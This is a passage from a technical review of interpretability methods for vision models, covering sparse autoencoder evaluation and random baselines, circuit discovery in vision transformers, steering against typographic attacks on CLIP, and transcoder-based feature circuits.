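Each Δ is the average change in whether at least one matched feature is on, and ranges from −1 to 1. This test shows what makes a feature respond, but not whether the feature affects the model's output.

Klotz and colleagues tested four kinds of SAE with 128 to 4,096 features, trained on image vectors from CLIP and DINOv2. Their baselines were an SAE with untrained, random weights and a set of random activations. The agreement score was clearly lower for both baselines with CLIP, and the edit score dropped almost to zero. The monosemanticity score, averaged over all features, differed little between trained SAEs and either baseline, though its inventors meant it for single features. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on a measure of how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original vectors.

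Groups of features matched attributes better than single features did, but every SAE scored well below ordinary linear probes trained on the same vectors, so the vectors hold attribute information that no small group of features captures. The result also depends on the list of attributes, because a feature for a real property that nobody annotated gets no credit.

### One feature, several verdicts

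In a hypothetical set of 100 bird photographs, 20 show a spotted breast, and most of those 20 show thrushes standing on fallen leaves. An SAE feature that responds to the leaves is active in 20 photographs, including 16 of the spotted birds, so as a detector of spotted breasts it has four false alarms and four misses. Its F1 score for "spotted breast" is 32 / 40 = 0.8, and a researcher would probably give it that label by mistake.

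The feature could also do well on most of the other tests. Its top images look alike, so its monosemanticity score is high. Participants in a psychophysics experiment could predict its response by noticing the leaves. It might reappear each time someone retrains the SAE, because leaves are common in the data. Removing it might stop a classifier from recognising thrushes, if the classifier relies on the leaves. But the edit test shows that the label is wrong, because painting spots on a plain breast doesn't alter the background, so the feature's activation doesn't change.

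Whole SAEs showed a similar pattern in the bird experiment. As Klotz and colleagues enlarged the dictionary of a Top-k SAE, its agreement with the annotations kept rising up to 2,048 features, but its edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches an attribute by accident. On the everyday scenes, agreement and edit scores were uncorrelated for groups of features and negatively correlated for single features. Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

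### Do the measures agree with one another?

SAEs rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few meaningful directions. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the measures researchers use to judge SAEs agree, rather than testing the hypothesis directly. The measures should agree if each tracks interpretability.

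The study adds a measure from language research, the autointerpretability score. A captioning model describes each of 16 squares of an image. A language model reads the captions for five top-activating images alongside the feature's activations and writes an explanation of the feature. It then uses that explanation to predict the activations on ten more images, half of them random. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. A good visual feature can score low if the captions leave out the relevant detail.

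In a small survey covering two features, the automated scores correlated with human participants' scores at r = 0.62. With only 14 usable images, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. Shuffling the captions reduced the automated score to about zero, which suggests that the score depends on their content.

Chiaburu and colleagues trained 27 SAEs on patch vectors, one for each combination of three vision models, three datasets and three kinds of SAE. These are the results for DINOv2 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Coherence is the similarity of the two most similar directions in the dictionary.

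| SAE | Features active | Variance explained | Coherence | Monosemanticity | Autointerpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 50.1% | 92.5% | 0.31 | 0.006 | 0.28 |
| Top-k | 20.0% | 91.8% | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 97.9% | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.43 |

The matching-pursuit SAE in this table has the highest autointerpretability score of the 27 SAEs and one of the lowest monosemanticity scores. Across all 27, the two measures didn't correlate strongly with each other or with any of the other measures. All the SAEs had good reconstruction, explaining at least 89% of the variance, but none scored above 0.44 for autointerpretability.

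Sparsity and coherence did correlate, with sparser SAEs having more similar directions. Chiaburu and colleagues see this as conflicting with the hypothesis, which would suggest that sparse features go with nearly perpendicular directions. But the comparison covered only three kinds of SAE, so the pattern could equally come from their designs, since matching pursuit is meant to cope with similar directions.

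The monosemanticity scores also call for caution. They are far below those of Pach and colleagues, and for every model and dataset they fall as the SAE becomes sparser. Dividing by the number of pairs, as in the printed formula, would have this effect. Chiaburu and colleagues point instead to their use of patches rather than whole images. If the formula is responsible, some of the disagreement between the measures comes from how the study calculated monosemanticity.

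### Random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test how well an SAE scores when it is prevented from learning part of what it should learn. They began with artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a direction in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four kinds of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance. However, three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, Top-k, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

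For real activations, they compared fully trained SAEs with versions in which one part stays random. A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions. In a soft-frozen decoder, training can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at or above 0.8. A frozen encoder keeps the random projections that determine when each feature is active. The table shows the results for one kind of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a language model. Probing measures how accurately a single feature predicts a concept, where chance is 0.5. Editing measures whether changing features alters one fact without altering others.

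| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Explanations written by a language model predicted with 90% accuracy when features of the fully trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) were active, and with 88% accuracy for the soft-frozen SAE. Probing scores may be high partly because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

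All these scored comparisons use language models. For vision, Korznikov and colleagues took Joseph and colleagues' SAEs for four layers of CLIP and compared them by eye with SAEs whose weights were entirely random. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than the random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The scored evidence for vision comes from Klotz and colleagues, whose trained SAEs clearly beat untrained ones. Untrained SAEs are an easier baseline to beat than soft-frozen SAEs, which neither group tested on a vision model.

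A frozen decoder also shows that stability between training runs, which archetypal SAEs are meant to provide, doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Two SAEs with decoders frozen at the same random vectors would have identical but meaningless feature directions.

### The matching-pursuit critique of SAE encoders

Some failures may come from the usual encoder rather than from the idea of a sparse dictionary. A standard SAE computes which features are active in one step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that this works only if the feature directions are nearly perpendicular, whereas concepts in natural data often overlap.

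In a two-dimensional example, the feature directions are dog (1, 0), wolf (0.8, 0.6) and snow (0, 1), and the activation is one part dog and 0.3 parts snow, or (1, 0.3). If the encoder compares the activation with each direction, the dot products are 1.0 for dog, 0.98 for wolf and 0.3 for snow. An SAE that keeps the two largest values selects dog and wolf. Matching pursuit selects one feature at a time. It selects dog first, subtracts it, and compares the remainder, (0, 0.3), with the directions again. The dot products are now 0.18 for wolf and 0.3 for snow, so it selects snow and the reconstruction is exact. A trained encoder can learn weights that differ from the feature directions, which may reduce the problem, but it still has to select all the features at once.

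Costa and colleagues built this procedure into an SAE and compared it with four standard kinds on handwritten digits from MNIST. Their SAE reconstructed the images better at every level of sparsity they tried, with half as many parameters. The directions in its dictionary were more similar to each other than those in the other SAEs, but the ones it selected for any single image were less similar. Its strongest features resembled whole digits, and later steps added pen strokes.

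Digits are much simpler than the activations of a vision transformer. The 27 SAEs of Chiaburu and colleagues provide some evidence closer to practice. The matching pursuit SAEs had the highest autointerpretability in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, with under 1% of features active. But they had the lowest monosemanticity in all nine, though the monosemanticity formula may explain that.

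### Replies in defence of SAEs

One defence against the random-baseline results is that single features need not match single concepts, as long as groups of features represent them. Korznikov and colleagues answer that people label and edit features one at a time, so accepting this defence would mean giving up the main uses of SAEs. They also tested the idea by letting the probe use five features, and the trained SAEs outperformed the best frozen version by a modest but consistent 3.0% to 7.9%.

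The word "match" in their conclusion is also debatable. Fully trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 of 30 and at editing in 20 of 30. The baselines are also only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still get 36% of its squared length from training, and its encoder can learn when the feature should be active. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had explanations that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy. However, raising the required similarity to 0.95, which leaves less than 10% of the squared length to training, lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

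Pach and colleagues defend SAEs by showing that their features can steer a model's output. They inserted an SAE after the CLIP encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and fixed one feature at a high value. When they turned up a "pencil" feature and asked for a love poem, LLaVA wrote a poem about pencils. They then steered 1,000 features, one at a time, while LLaVA described a blank white image in one word. The CLIP similarity between that word and the images that activate the feature most rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of images and class names average 0.185, and correct pairs average 0.283.

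The steering results from Pach and colleagues are causal evidence that many features in a vision encoder push the output towards what their top images show. But they compared steering only with no steering. An SAE with a soft-frozen decoder edited Gemma's facts as well as a trained one did, so an SAE of that kind might steer LLaVA too.

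## Finding circuits among attention heads and MLP blocks

Turning up a "pencil" feature can change what a model writes, but this doesn't show which attention heads and MLP blocks carry the change to the output. Circuit studies look for that route by removing components or connections from a network until little remains beyond what one behaviour needs, such as recognising zebras. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) remove connections between the heads and MLP blocks of a ViT, using a method called Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery).

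### Choosing a corrupted image

Activation patching removes a connection by replacing its values with those from a run on a corrupted image, which lacks the property under study. The method can detect only connections whose values differ between the original and corrupted runs, whatever causes the difference, so the choice of corrupted image partly determines which circuit it finds.

Blurring a photograph removes fine texture but leaves colours and rough shapes. A head that recognises zebras by their outline may give nearly the same output in the sharp and blurred runs, so patching it would seem to have no effect. Moderate blur also leaves plenty of evidence for the class. In *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), ResNet-101 classified 57% of defocused photographs correctly, compared with 78% of sharp ones. Heavy noise removes more information, but a noisy image is unlike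 the training data, so some of the difference between the runs will come from the network's response to noise.

Using a photograph of another class as the corrupted input keeps it a natural image, but replacing a zebra on grass with a church in a city also changes the background, the lighting and the object's position. The resulting circuit includes any components that distinguish the two pictures, and the corrupted run supplies positive evidence for "church".

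Żukowska and colleagues cut out the object with a segmentation mask and let an inpainting model fill the hole with plausible background. Of the four options, this comes closest to changing one name in a sentence, but it biases the search against context. Grass around the object, for example, appears in both pictures, so a connection that carries only "grass" has about the same value in both runs, and removing it has almost no effect. The researchers want this because it directs the search towards the object, but the full model may well use the grass. Vilas and colleagues found that many background patches point to the correct class even without the object. A circuit from inpainted pairs therefore describes what the object adds to a prediction that the background may already favour.

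### Counting the connections

Vi-CD treats the network as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP blocks and the output scores. An edge runs from each component to every later one that reads the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's contribution to a later component's input without changing the others.

Żukowska and colleagues simplify by having all the heads in a layer share a single input node, though each head still sends its output separately. A circuit can therefore include an edge from the third MLP block to the attention block of layer 7, but it can't show which of that layer's 12 heads uses the information.

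The reduction can be counted for a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Layer l has 1 + 13(l − 1) possible senders before it, which are the input plus 12 heads and one MLP block for each earlier layer. Summed over the 12 layers, this gives 870. Each MLP block can also read the 12 heads of its own layer, which adds 144 edges, and the output reads all 157 senders.

| Receiver | Shared input node | Separate input for each head |
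|---|---|---|
| Attention | 870 | 10,440 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 1,014 |
| Output | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 2,041 | 11,611 |

*Seeing Through Circuits* gives no total edge count, but it puts the reduction at a factor of roughly the number of heads, here 12. That is right for edges into attention, but the whole graph shrinks by a factor of only 5.7 because the number of other edges doesn't change. GPT-2 Small has the same number of layers and heads, so it can be used to check the counting rule. If every head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, the rule gives 870 × 36 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491 edges, the number that Anani and colleagues report for that model.

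### Removing one edge at a time

The search adapts ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. On one task in GPT-2 Small, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

Let r_u(x) be what component u writes to the residual stream on the clean image x, and r_u(x̃) what it writes on the corrupted image x̃. The input to component v is then

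in_v = Σ_u [ i_uv · r_u(x) + (1 − i_uv) · r_u(x̃) ]

where i_uv is 1 if the edge from u to v is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Edges in the circuit carry the zebra, and all other edges carry the same scene without it.

Suppose an MLP block takes input from three components, and their contributions along one direction are 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0 on the clean image and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 on the corrupted one. The normal input is 3.5. Removing an edge replaces its clean contribution with the corrupted one, so removing the first edge lowers the input to 1.8, removing the second changes nothing, and removing the third lowers it to 3.3. The second edge might carry information about the grass, but it is left out of the circuit even if the model relies on it, because its contribution is the same on both images.

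Vi-CD starts with every edge in place, removes one, and measures the change in the target class's score. If the score drops by less than a threshold, the edge stays out and the search continues from the smaller graph. An appendix states the opposite rule, presumably by mistake. Each search uses 128 images that the model classifies correctly. Żukowska and colleagues choose the thresholds so that a circuit retains more than 80% of the model's performance.

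*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out that attention heads are often polysemantic, so a circuit built from whole heads can be hard to interpret even if every edge is correct.

### Faster estimates from gradients

Vi-CD has to patch every edge at least once. Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe attribution patching as a faster alternative. Applied to edges, it has the name edge attribution patching (EAP), and it estimates the effect of patching all edges at once:

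estimated effect = (r_u(x̃) − r_u(x)) · g_v

Here g_v is the gradient of the target score with respect to v's input on the clean run. The estimate is exact if the score is linear in that input, but it fails if the score levels off. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an input s until s = 1 and then stays flat, and that s is 3 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the score by 1, but the gradient at s = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two runs. At s = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, the gradients are 1, 0 and 0. Multiplying their average, 1/3, by the drop of 3 in s gives the correct drop of 1 in the score.

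Żukowska and colleagues ran all three methods on the same simplified graph of a supervised ViT-B and a CLIP ViT-B/32. In the supervised model, Vi-CD kept near-perfect accuracy on the target class with fewer than 10% of the edges (about 200 of 2,041). Its circuits were about a tenth the size of EAP-IG circuits with similar accuracy. EAP did little better than removing edges at random.

Averaging over 3, 5 or 10 points made little difference to EAP-IG, so levelling off is probably not the main reason it lags behind. A more likely reason is that the gradient methods score each edge only once, while all the other edges are still in place. If two edges carry the same information, each looks dispensable, so these methods may remove both. Vi-CD removes the first edge before it tests the second, and the score then depends on the second.

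### What accuracy on one class leaves open

By the definition in *Seeing Through Circuits*, a circuit is faithful if

performance of the full model − performance of the circuit ≤ ε

for some small ε. For a class circuit, performance means accuracy on images of that class. A circuit that answered "zebra" to every picture would score 100%, so this measure can't rule such a circuit out. The pruning rule even makes a bias of this kind plausible, because it protects only the zebra score. An edge that carries evidence for "horse" can go without lowering that score, and its absence may make mistakes on zebra photographs rarer.

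The background also contributes to the result, because edges outside the circuit still carry the inpainted scene. If the model can guess "zebra" from a savannah alone, a circuit with no edges would get some images right. Random pruning roughly estimates this baseline accuracy, and Vi-CD's circuits score well above it.

Anani and colleagues' results suggest how large a bias towards one class can become, although their main experiments use convolutional networks. Their circuits are sets of channels, where each channel is the output of one learned filter. They set all other channels to zero and test each circuit on images of its own class. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool standard classifiers, the full ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the circuits 94%. They take this as evidence that the circuits generalise better, but a circuit that overturns most of the model's answers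 does not describe well how the model works. It counts as faithful under the inequality above only because the inequality limits losses and not gains.

The circuits scored 98% on ImageNet-O, against 81% for the full model. The objects in that set belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a high score means that the circuits classify pictures of other things as their own class.

Żukowska and colleagues partly tested whether circuits predict the same class for every image. They took faithful CLIP circuits for ten very different classes, including tench and church, merged the circuits of each pair of classes, and tested the merged circuits on images of both. The merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training, so they don't always predict the same class, but a single circuit still might. A tench circuit that always predicts "tench" could start to discriminate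 once the church circuit restores the edges that carry evidence for churches. A direct test would be to run the tench circuit on images of churches, paired with their own inpainted versions, and count how often it predicts "tench".

Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, had already tested circuits on classes that should be recognisable without them. They pasted pairs of objects onto a neutral background to create 20 classes such as "tabby-pajama", and fine-tuned the convolutional network InceptionV1 to recognise them. They then searched for the neurons that detect each object. To score a pair of neurons, m in one layer and n in the next, they multiplied m's activation by the gradient of n's activation with respect to m's, and kept the neurons with the highest total scores.

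Cutting the "tabby" circuit lowered accuracy on the classes that contain a tabby and slightly raised it on the others. When shown a picture of a sports car and a loafer, the network without its "sports car" circuit gave roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer. This experiment shows that the circuit matters for one object rather than for all of them, but it doesn't measure what the circuit can do alone.

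### Redundant routes or an unstable search

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each class, using a different sample of 128 images each time. The Jaccard similarity between the edges of two circuits for the same class was between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 means identical. Two circuits of equal size with that similarity share 75% to 89% of their edges. Two random circuits, each with a tenth of the graph's edges, would have a similarity of about 0.05, so the search clearly finds something repeatable. Circuits for related classes also overlapped more than those for unrelated ones. For example, the circuit for Pembroke corgis was more similar to the one for Cardigan corgis than to the one for revolvers.

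Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining edges to redundancy in the model, where several partly overlapping subgraphs can do the same job. In their appendix, they also mention randomness in the search, in which small early differences between runs can grow.

If two edges are interchangeable and the search always visits them in the same order, it removes the first and keeps the second every time. Redundancy therefore makes runs differ only when something else changes between them, such as the sample of images. The overlap between runs rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images, so at least some of the variation comes from small samples. Redundancy may account for some variation that would remain even with more images.

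One could separate the two explanations by testing a circuit made of only the edges that appear in every run. If this core is as accurate as the full circuits, the other edges are mostly noise near the threshold. If it fails while each full circuit succeeds, the variable edges can substitute for one another. Żukowska and colleagues compare the cores of different classes but don't report how well a core performs alone. They find that edges leaving attention heads are the least stable, so a single run supports only limited conclusions about a particular head.

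Anani and colleagues deal with instability by leaving unstable components out. They start with any method that selects components from a set of images, delete each image with probability p, run the method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit if the method selects it with a probability above a threshold τ. The decision then provably stays the same for any dataset within r edits, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one image:

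r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, which rounds down to one edit. This is a modest guarantee, since the standard vision experiments use 50 images per class. Raising p to 0.99 extends the guarantee to 59 edits, but each deletion then leaves hardly any of the 50 images. With 1,000 images per class, circuits certified for 59 edits still outperformed uncertified ones.

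The certificate covers which components are selected, but not what they represent. If every photograph of a crocodile shows water, the circuit will include a channel that detects water no matter how one samples the photographs. Certification also helped ViTs much less than ResNets. On ResNet-101, it raised the circuits' best ImageNet accuracy from 83% to 95%, measured on the same images used in the search. On ViT-B/16, certified and uncertified circuits differed in accuracy by at most about two points.

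The choice of components may contribute to this. For the ViT, Anani and colleagues used the 768 output channels of each MLP block, 9,216 in all, and no attention heads. These channels are coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues argue that such coordinates have no special significance, so there is little reason to expect a single channel to correspond to a single property of the image.

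### Steering against typographic attacks

Żukowska and colleagues also searched for the circuits behind typographic attacks on CLIP. They reversed the usual roles, using the image with misleading text as the clean input and the same image without text as the corrupted one, so that the circuit would contain the edges that carry information about the text.

They then computed, for each component and patch position, the average difference v between its normalised output with and without text. During use, they subtract this direction from the component's output h:

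h′ = h − α · max(0, c) · v, with c = ⟨h, v⟩ / ‖v‖²

The factor α sets the strength of the edit, and the maximum ensures that the edit only removes the text direction and never adds it. The table shows averages over 13 attack words. Attack success is how often the model's first answer is the written word.

| Text added to the image | Attack success | Accuracy without text | Accuracy under attack |
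|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words along the border (bezel) | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the strength at which attack success falls by 90%, so the accuracy lost on ordinary images is more informative than the drop in attack success. The model loses a little over one point for large and small text, and 7.2 points for bezel text. They attribute the larger loss to the bezel attack changing the picture more intrusively.

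The unsteered figures for bezel and small text look wrong. Elsewhere, the paper reports that the word "orange" fooled the model 56.5% of the time as large text, 84.3% as small text and 83.2% as bezel text. In the steering results, the unsteered figures for "orange" are 59.1%, 58.1% and 57.2%. For other words too, all three unsteered figures are close to the one for large text. These figures would make sense if all three defences had been tested on large-text images, in which case the last two rows of the table don't measure protection against small and bezel text.

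Controls support the choice of edges. Steering the same number of random edges reduced attack success less, and steering edges outside the circuit sometimes increased it. Steering only the early part of the circuit was often enough, whereas Dyslexify mostly removes heads in the second half of the network. These findings are compatible if patch tokens carry information about the text before it reaches the CLS token. However, steering changes a component's output, and if every later component receives that change, the experiment shows which components matter but much less about which edges do.

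A second application used the RoCOCO benchmark, which inserts words such as weapon names into captions and measures how often a model matches a harmless image with such a caption. Steering three weapon circuits lowered this rate from 11.68% to between 4.86% and 5.69%. Steering random edges also lowered it, to about 9%, so roughly two-fifths of the improvement didn't depend on having found the right edges.

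Rajaram and colleagues had already used a circuit against this kind of attack in a narrower setting. They overlaid pictures of red and green traffic lights with the name of the other colour, used a sample of 50 images to find the neurons that process the text, and silenced those neurons. CLIP's accuracy on the attacked images rose from 3% to 87%. They describe channels in layers 2 to 4, which fits CLIP's convolutional encoders better than its transformers, so this result may not apply to ViTs.

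### Neuron paths and the claim to be first

Żukowska and colleagues write that earlier vision research considered only circuits of neurons, and that Vi-CD is the first method to find circuits of edges in ViTs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) take the neuron-based approach in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, picking one of the 3,072 MLP neurons in each layer to form a path from input to output. When they scored neurons one at a time, the most influential ones were in nearly opposite layers in a supervised ViT and in a masked autoencoder, a model that first learns by filling in hidden patches. Because such a ranking can leave some layers without any important neuron, they scored neurons jointly instead.

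The score of a path rests on F, the probability of the correct class when every chosen neuron has α times its normal activation w:

score = Σₙ wₙ ∫₀¹ Σₗ (∂F/∂wₗ) dα

The search goes through the layers in order and adds the neuron that raises the score most. Wang and colleagues report that images of one class tend to share a path and that similar classes have similar paths. Vi-CD's circuits also overlap for related classes.

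The formula multiplies each neuron's activation by the summed gradients of all the chosen neurons. Integrated gradients would multiply each activation by that neuron's own gradient, and the total would equal the actual change in F. Suppose one neuron has activation 1 and adds 0.2 to the probability, while a second has activation 4 and no effect. Their true joint effect is 0.2, but the formula gives (1 + 4) × (0.2 + 0) = 1.0. A neuron can therefore be included in the path because it is strongly active, even if it has no effect on the output. The score also doesn't test whether the chosen neurons pass information to one another, although the word "path" suggests that they do.

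Vi-CD is new in testing connections directly, but the statement that vision research had considered only neurons is too broad. Rajaram and colleagues select neurons by the links between layers, and one of their interventions blocks the paths between two layers without affecting the rest of the network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extracts the connections that convolutional networks use for each category. The toolkit that Joseph and colleagues released in 2025 already connected ViTs to ACDC, and Żukowska and colleagues built their EAP and EAP-IG baselines on it. None of the publications by Rajaram, Andrade or Joseph and their colleagues presents edge circuits for a ViT, so the narrower claim about such circuits may well be correct.

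## Finding circuits among learned features

A circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks shows where information flows but not what the information is. For example, an edge in a zebra circuit from *Seeing Through Circuits* could carry information about stripes, legs or both. Feature circuits instead use learned features as nodes, such as those of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Their edges show how features in one layer affect those in later layers. If the labels are right, an edge from "graffiti" to "freight car" describes a step in the model's processing. However, the features come from a second network that only approximates the model.

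### Replacing the residual stream

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* substitutes SAE features for the residual stream at every layer. The researchers trained Top-k SAEs on a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2, and chose ones that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Each node in the resulting graph is a feature, averaged over all tokens, or the reconstruction error of a layer. Edges connect adjacent layers, and the importance of an edge from feature u to feature d is

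I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the score of the target class minus the average score of all classes, and u′ is the median activation of u over the dataset. If u is 2 above its median, each unit of u raises d by 0.5, and each unit of d raises m by 3, the edge has an importance of 3.

The search starts by picking the k most important features in the last layer. It then picks the k features in the layer below with the strongest edges to those, and repeats this step down to the first layer. The edges skip over whole transformer blocks, which keeps the graph small, but an edge can't be used to tell whether attention or the MLP block made the connection.

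To find out what the features represent, the researchers annotated 200 per layer in each model, about 6,600 in all, and cross-checked the labels. In a separate blind test, they and 16 people from outside the field rated how interpretable features and ordinary neurons were. Both groups rated the features higher in every layer. Features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers. One type of feature responded to the narrow space between two objects.

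Some early features depend on the patch grid. A detector for L-shaped corners responds when the corner fits inside a patch but not when it is split between patches. Other features respond to curves at a particular angle or to a particular row or column of the image.

The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green, which dominate layers 0 to 5. Features for round shapes appear by layer 6, features for round fruit by layer 8, and a feature specific to Granny Smith apples in layer 9. Many strongly connected features point in similar directions, so some of the connections between them probably show the skip connection carrying "green" forward unchanged. A circuit for an upper curve looks more like a computation, because colour contrasts feed a line detector, which feeds curve detectors. Researchers had already found the same sequence in InceptionV1, a convolutional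 network.

The study measures faithfulness as the share of the class score that a circuit preserves when everything else is ablated, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit | Supervised ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Selected features, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

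The correction reduces noise in the gradients. In CLIP, applying it makes more difference than choosing between features and neurons does without it. A second test removes the circuit and measures how much of the score is lost. Removing the best circuits eliminated more than 99% of the score, but removing random features eliminated 78% to 90%, so this test provides little evidence of whether a circuit is the right one.

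The researchers then used the circuits to reduce the model's reliance on misleading cues. They took seven ImageNet classes with known cues, such as graffiti on freight cars, traced a circuit from one image of each class, and ablated the feature for the cue. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. The model's chance of ranking an image of the real object above one that shows only the cue (the area under the ROC curve) rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, a method that analyses each class's whole training set, reached 0.917. Since the researchers knew which cues to look for, the experiment is weaker evidence that a circuit would reveal an unknown cue.

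### Transcoders and edge weights

A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts its output:

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_decᵀ z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖²

Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it writes to the residual stream. The edge weight from feature s to a later feature t is the activation of s times a gradient:

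A(s → t) = a_s · ∂a_t/∂a_s

If one treats layer normalisation as a fixed scaling, the gradient between two features at a single token is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector and the later feature's encoder vector. Suppose a "flame" feature has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.8), and a later "anger" feature has an encoder vector of (0.5, 0.5). The dot product is 0.7, and multiplying it by the activation gives an edge weight of 1.4. Only the activation depends on the image, so a researcher can find which features could affect each other without running the model.

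### How CLIP recognises abstract concepts

An icon can suggest an abstract concept such as anger with a flame or a frowning face, a kind of substitution linguists call metonymy. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether vision models recognise abstract concepts through concrete things in the same way. They selected 1,355 words that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, and collected 269,610 icons for them. A language model listed what each icon showed and sorted the items into perceptual properties (such as colours and shapes), objects, abstract ideas and text.

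Researchers trained a transcoder for every layer of a CLIP model and of DINOv2, and traced circuits for 3,000 icons. Tracing starts with one unit of credit at the score of the target word and passes it back along the positive edges, in proportion to their weights. If the "flame" feature has an edge of weight 3 to the score and the "pink" feature has one of weight 1, they receive 0.75 and 0.25, and the method then passes each share back to earlier features. It discards negative edges, so the circuits don't show features that count against a concept.

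Circuits in CLIP contained 162 features on average. Perceptual features received the most credit in every layer, and the shares of the other three types grew gradually with depth. Many paths ran through objects, as the hypothesis predicts, but colours and shapes dominated many others all the way to the target.

Three annotators also judged 300 high-credit links between a concrete label and a target word. Where a majority agreed, they classed 45.6% of the links as metonymic and found some specific relation between label and target in 74.6%, compared with 22.9% when labels were paired with the wrong target. A label's credit correlated only weakly (about 0.07) with how strongly it was associated with the target word in the training captions, so the circuits did not simply follow the captions. Noise in the labels would also lower this correlation.

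When an icon contained the target word as text, CLIP used a different path. One such path, to the word "bang", went from features for black strokes through "cartoon" to "font". Text features were much less dominant in DINOv2, which is consistent with its having been trained without captions.

To test whether the circuits matter, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the outputs of the features that received the most credit. At the second-highest noise level, disturbing features that held half of the credit reduced the probability of the correct word about sevenfold. At the highest level, the log loss (the negative log of that probability) rose by 1.45 to 3.40 as they disturbed more of the circuit. Disturbing the same number of random features from outside the circuit raised it by at most 0.0058. The gap is large, but most features outside the circuit are inactive on any given icon, so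 equally active features would have made a stricter comparison.

### Active features, patch averages and labels

Ding and colleagues let each transcoder use 1,024 of its 49,152 features per token, more than the 768 numbers in the MLP output. Joseph and colleagues' densest SAEs have the same problem. The transcoder still has to predict the output from the input, so its explained variance of 92.2% isn't automatic, but it doesn't have to find a compact description. About 5% of all features, or roughly 29,000 over the 12 layers, are active somewhere in a typical icon.

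That number matters for interpreting another test, in which Ding and colleagues kept the circuit and ablated everything else. The score for the target word was then close to its value with everything ablated, and no better than with a random circuit of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of features outside the circuit recovered half of the original score, and restoring 4% recovered 98%. Restoring outside features hardly helped when a random circuit was used instead. Ding and colleagues conclude that the circuit is a necessary backbone that needs only a small complement of other features. But if the percentages refer to all features outside the circuit, 4% is about 23,600 features, or most of those active on the icon. The circuit is necessary by this test, but it accounts for the prediction only in combination with many features outside it.

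Averaging activations over patches makes the circuits readable but favours features that are weakly active everywhere. A flame detector with an activation of 10 on one of 49 patches averages about 0.2, less than a background-colour feature with an activation of 0.3 on every patch. This may partly explain why perceptual features dominate. Averaging also hides location, so a flame in one corner and a face in another can appear connected even if neither patch has received information from the other.

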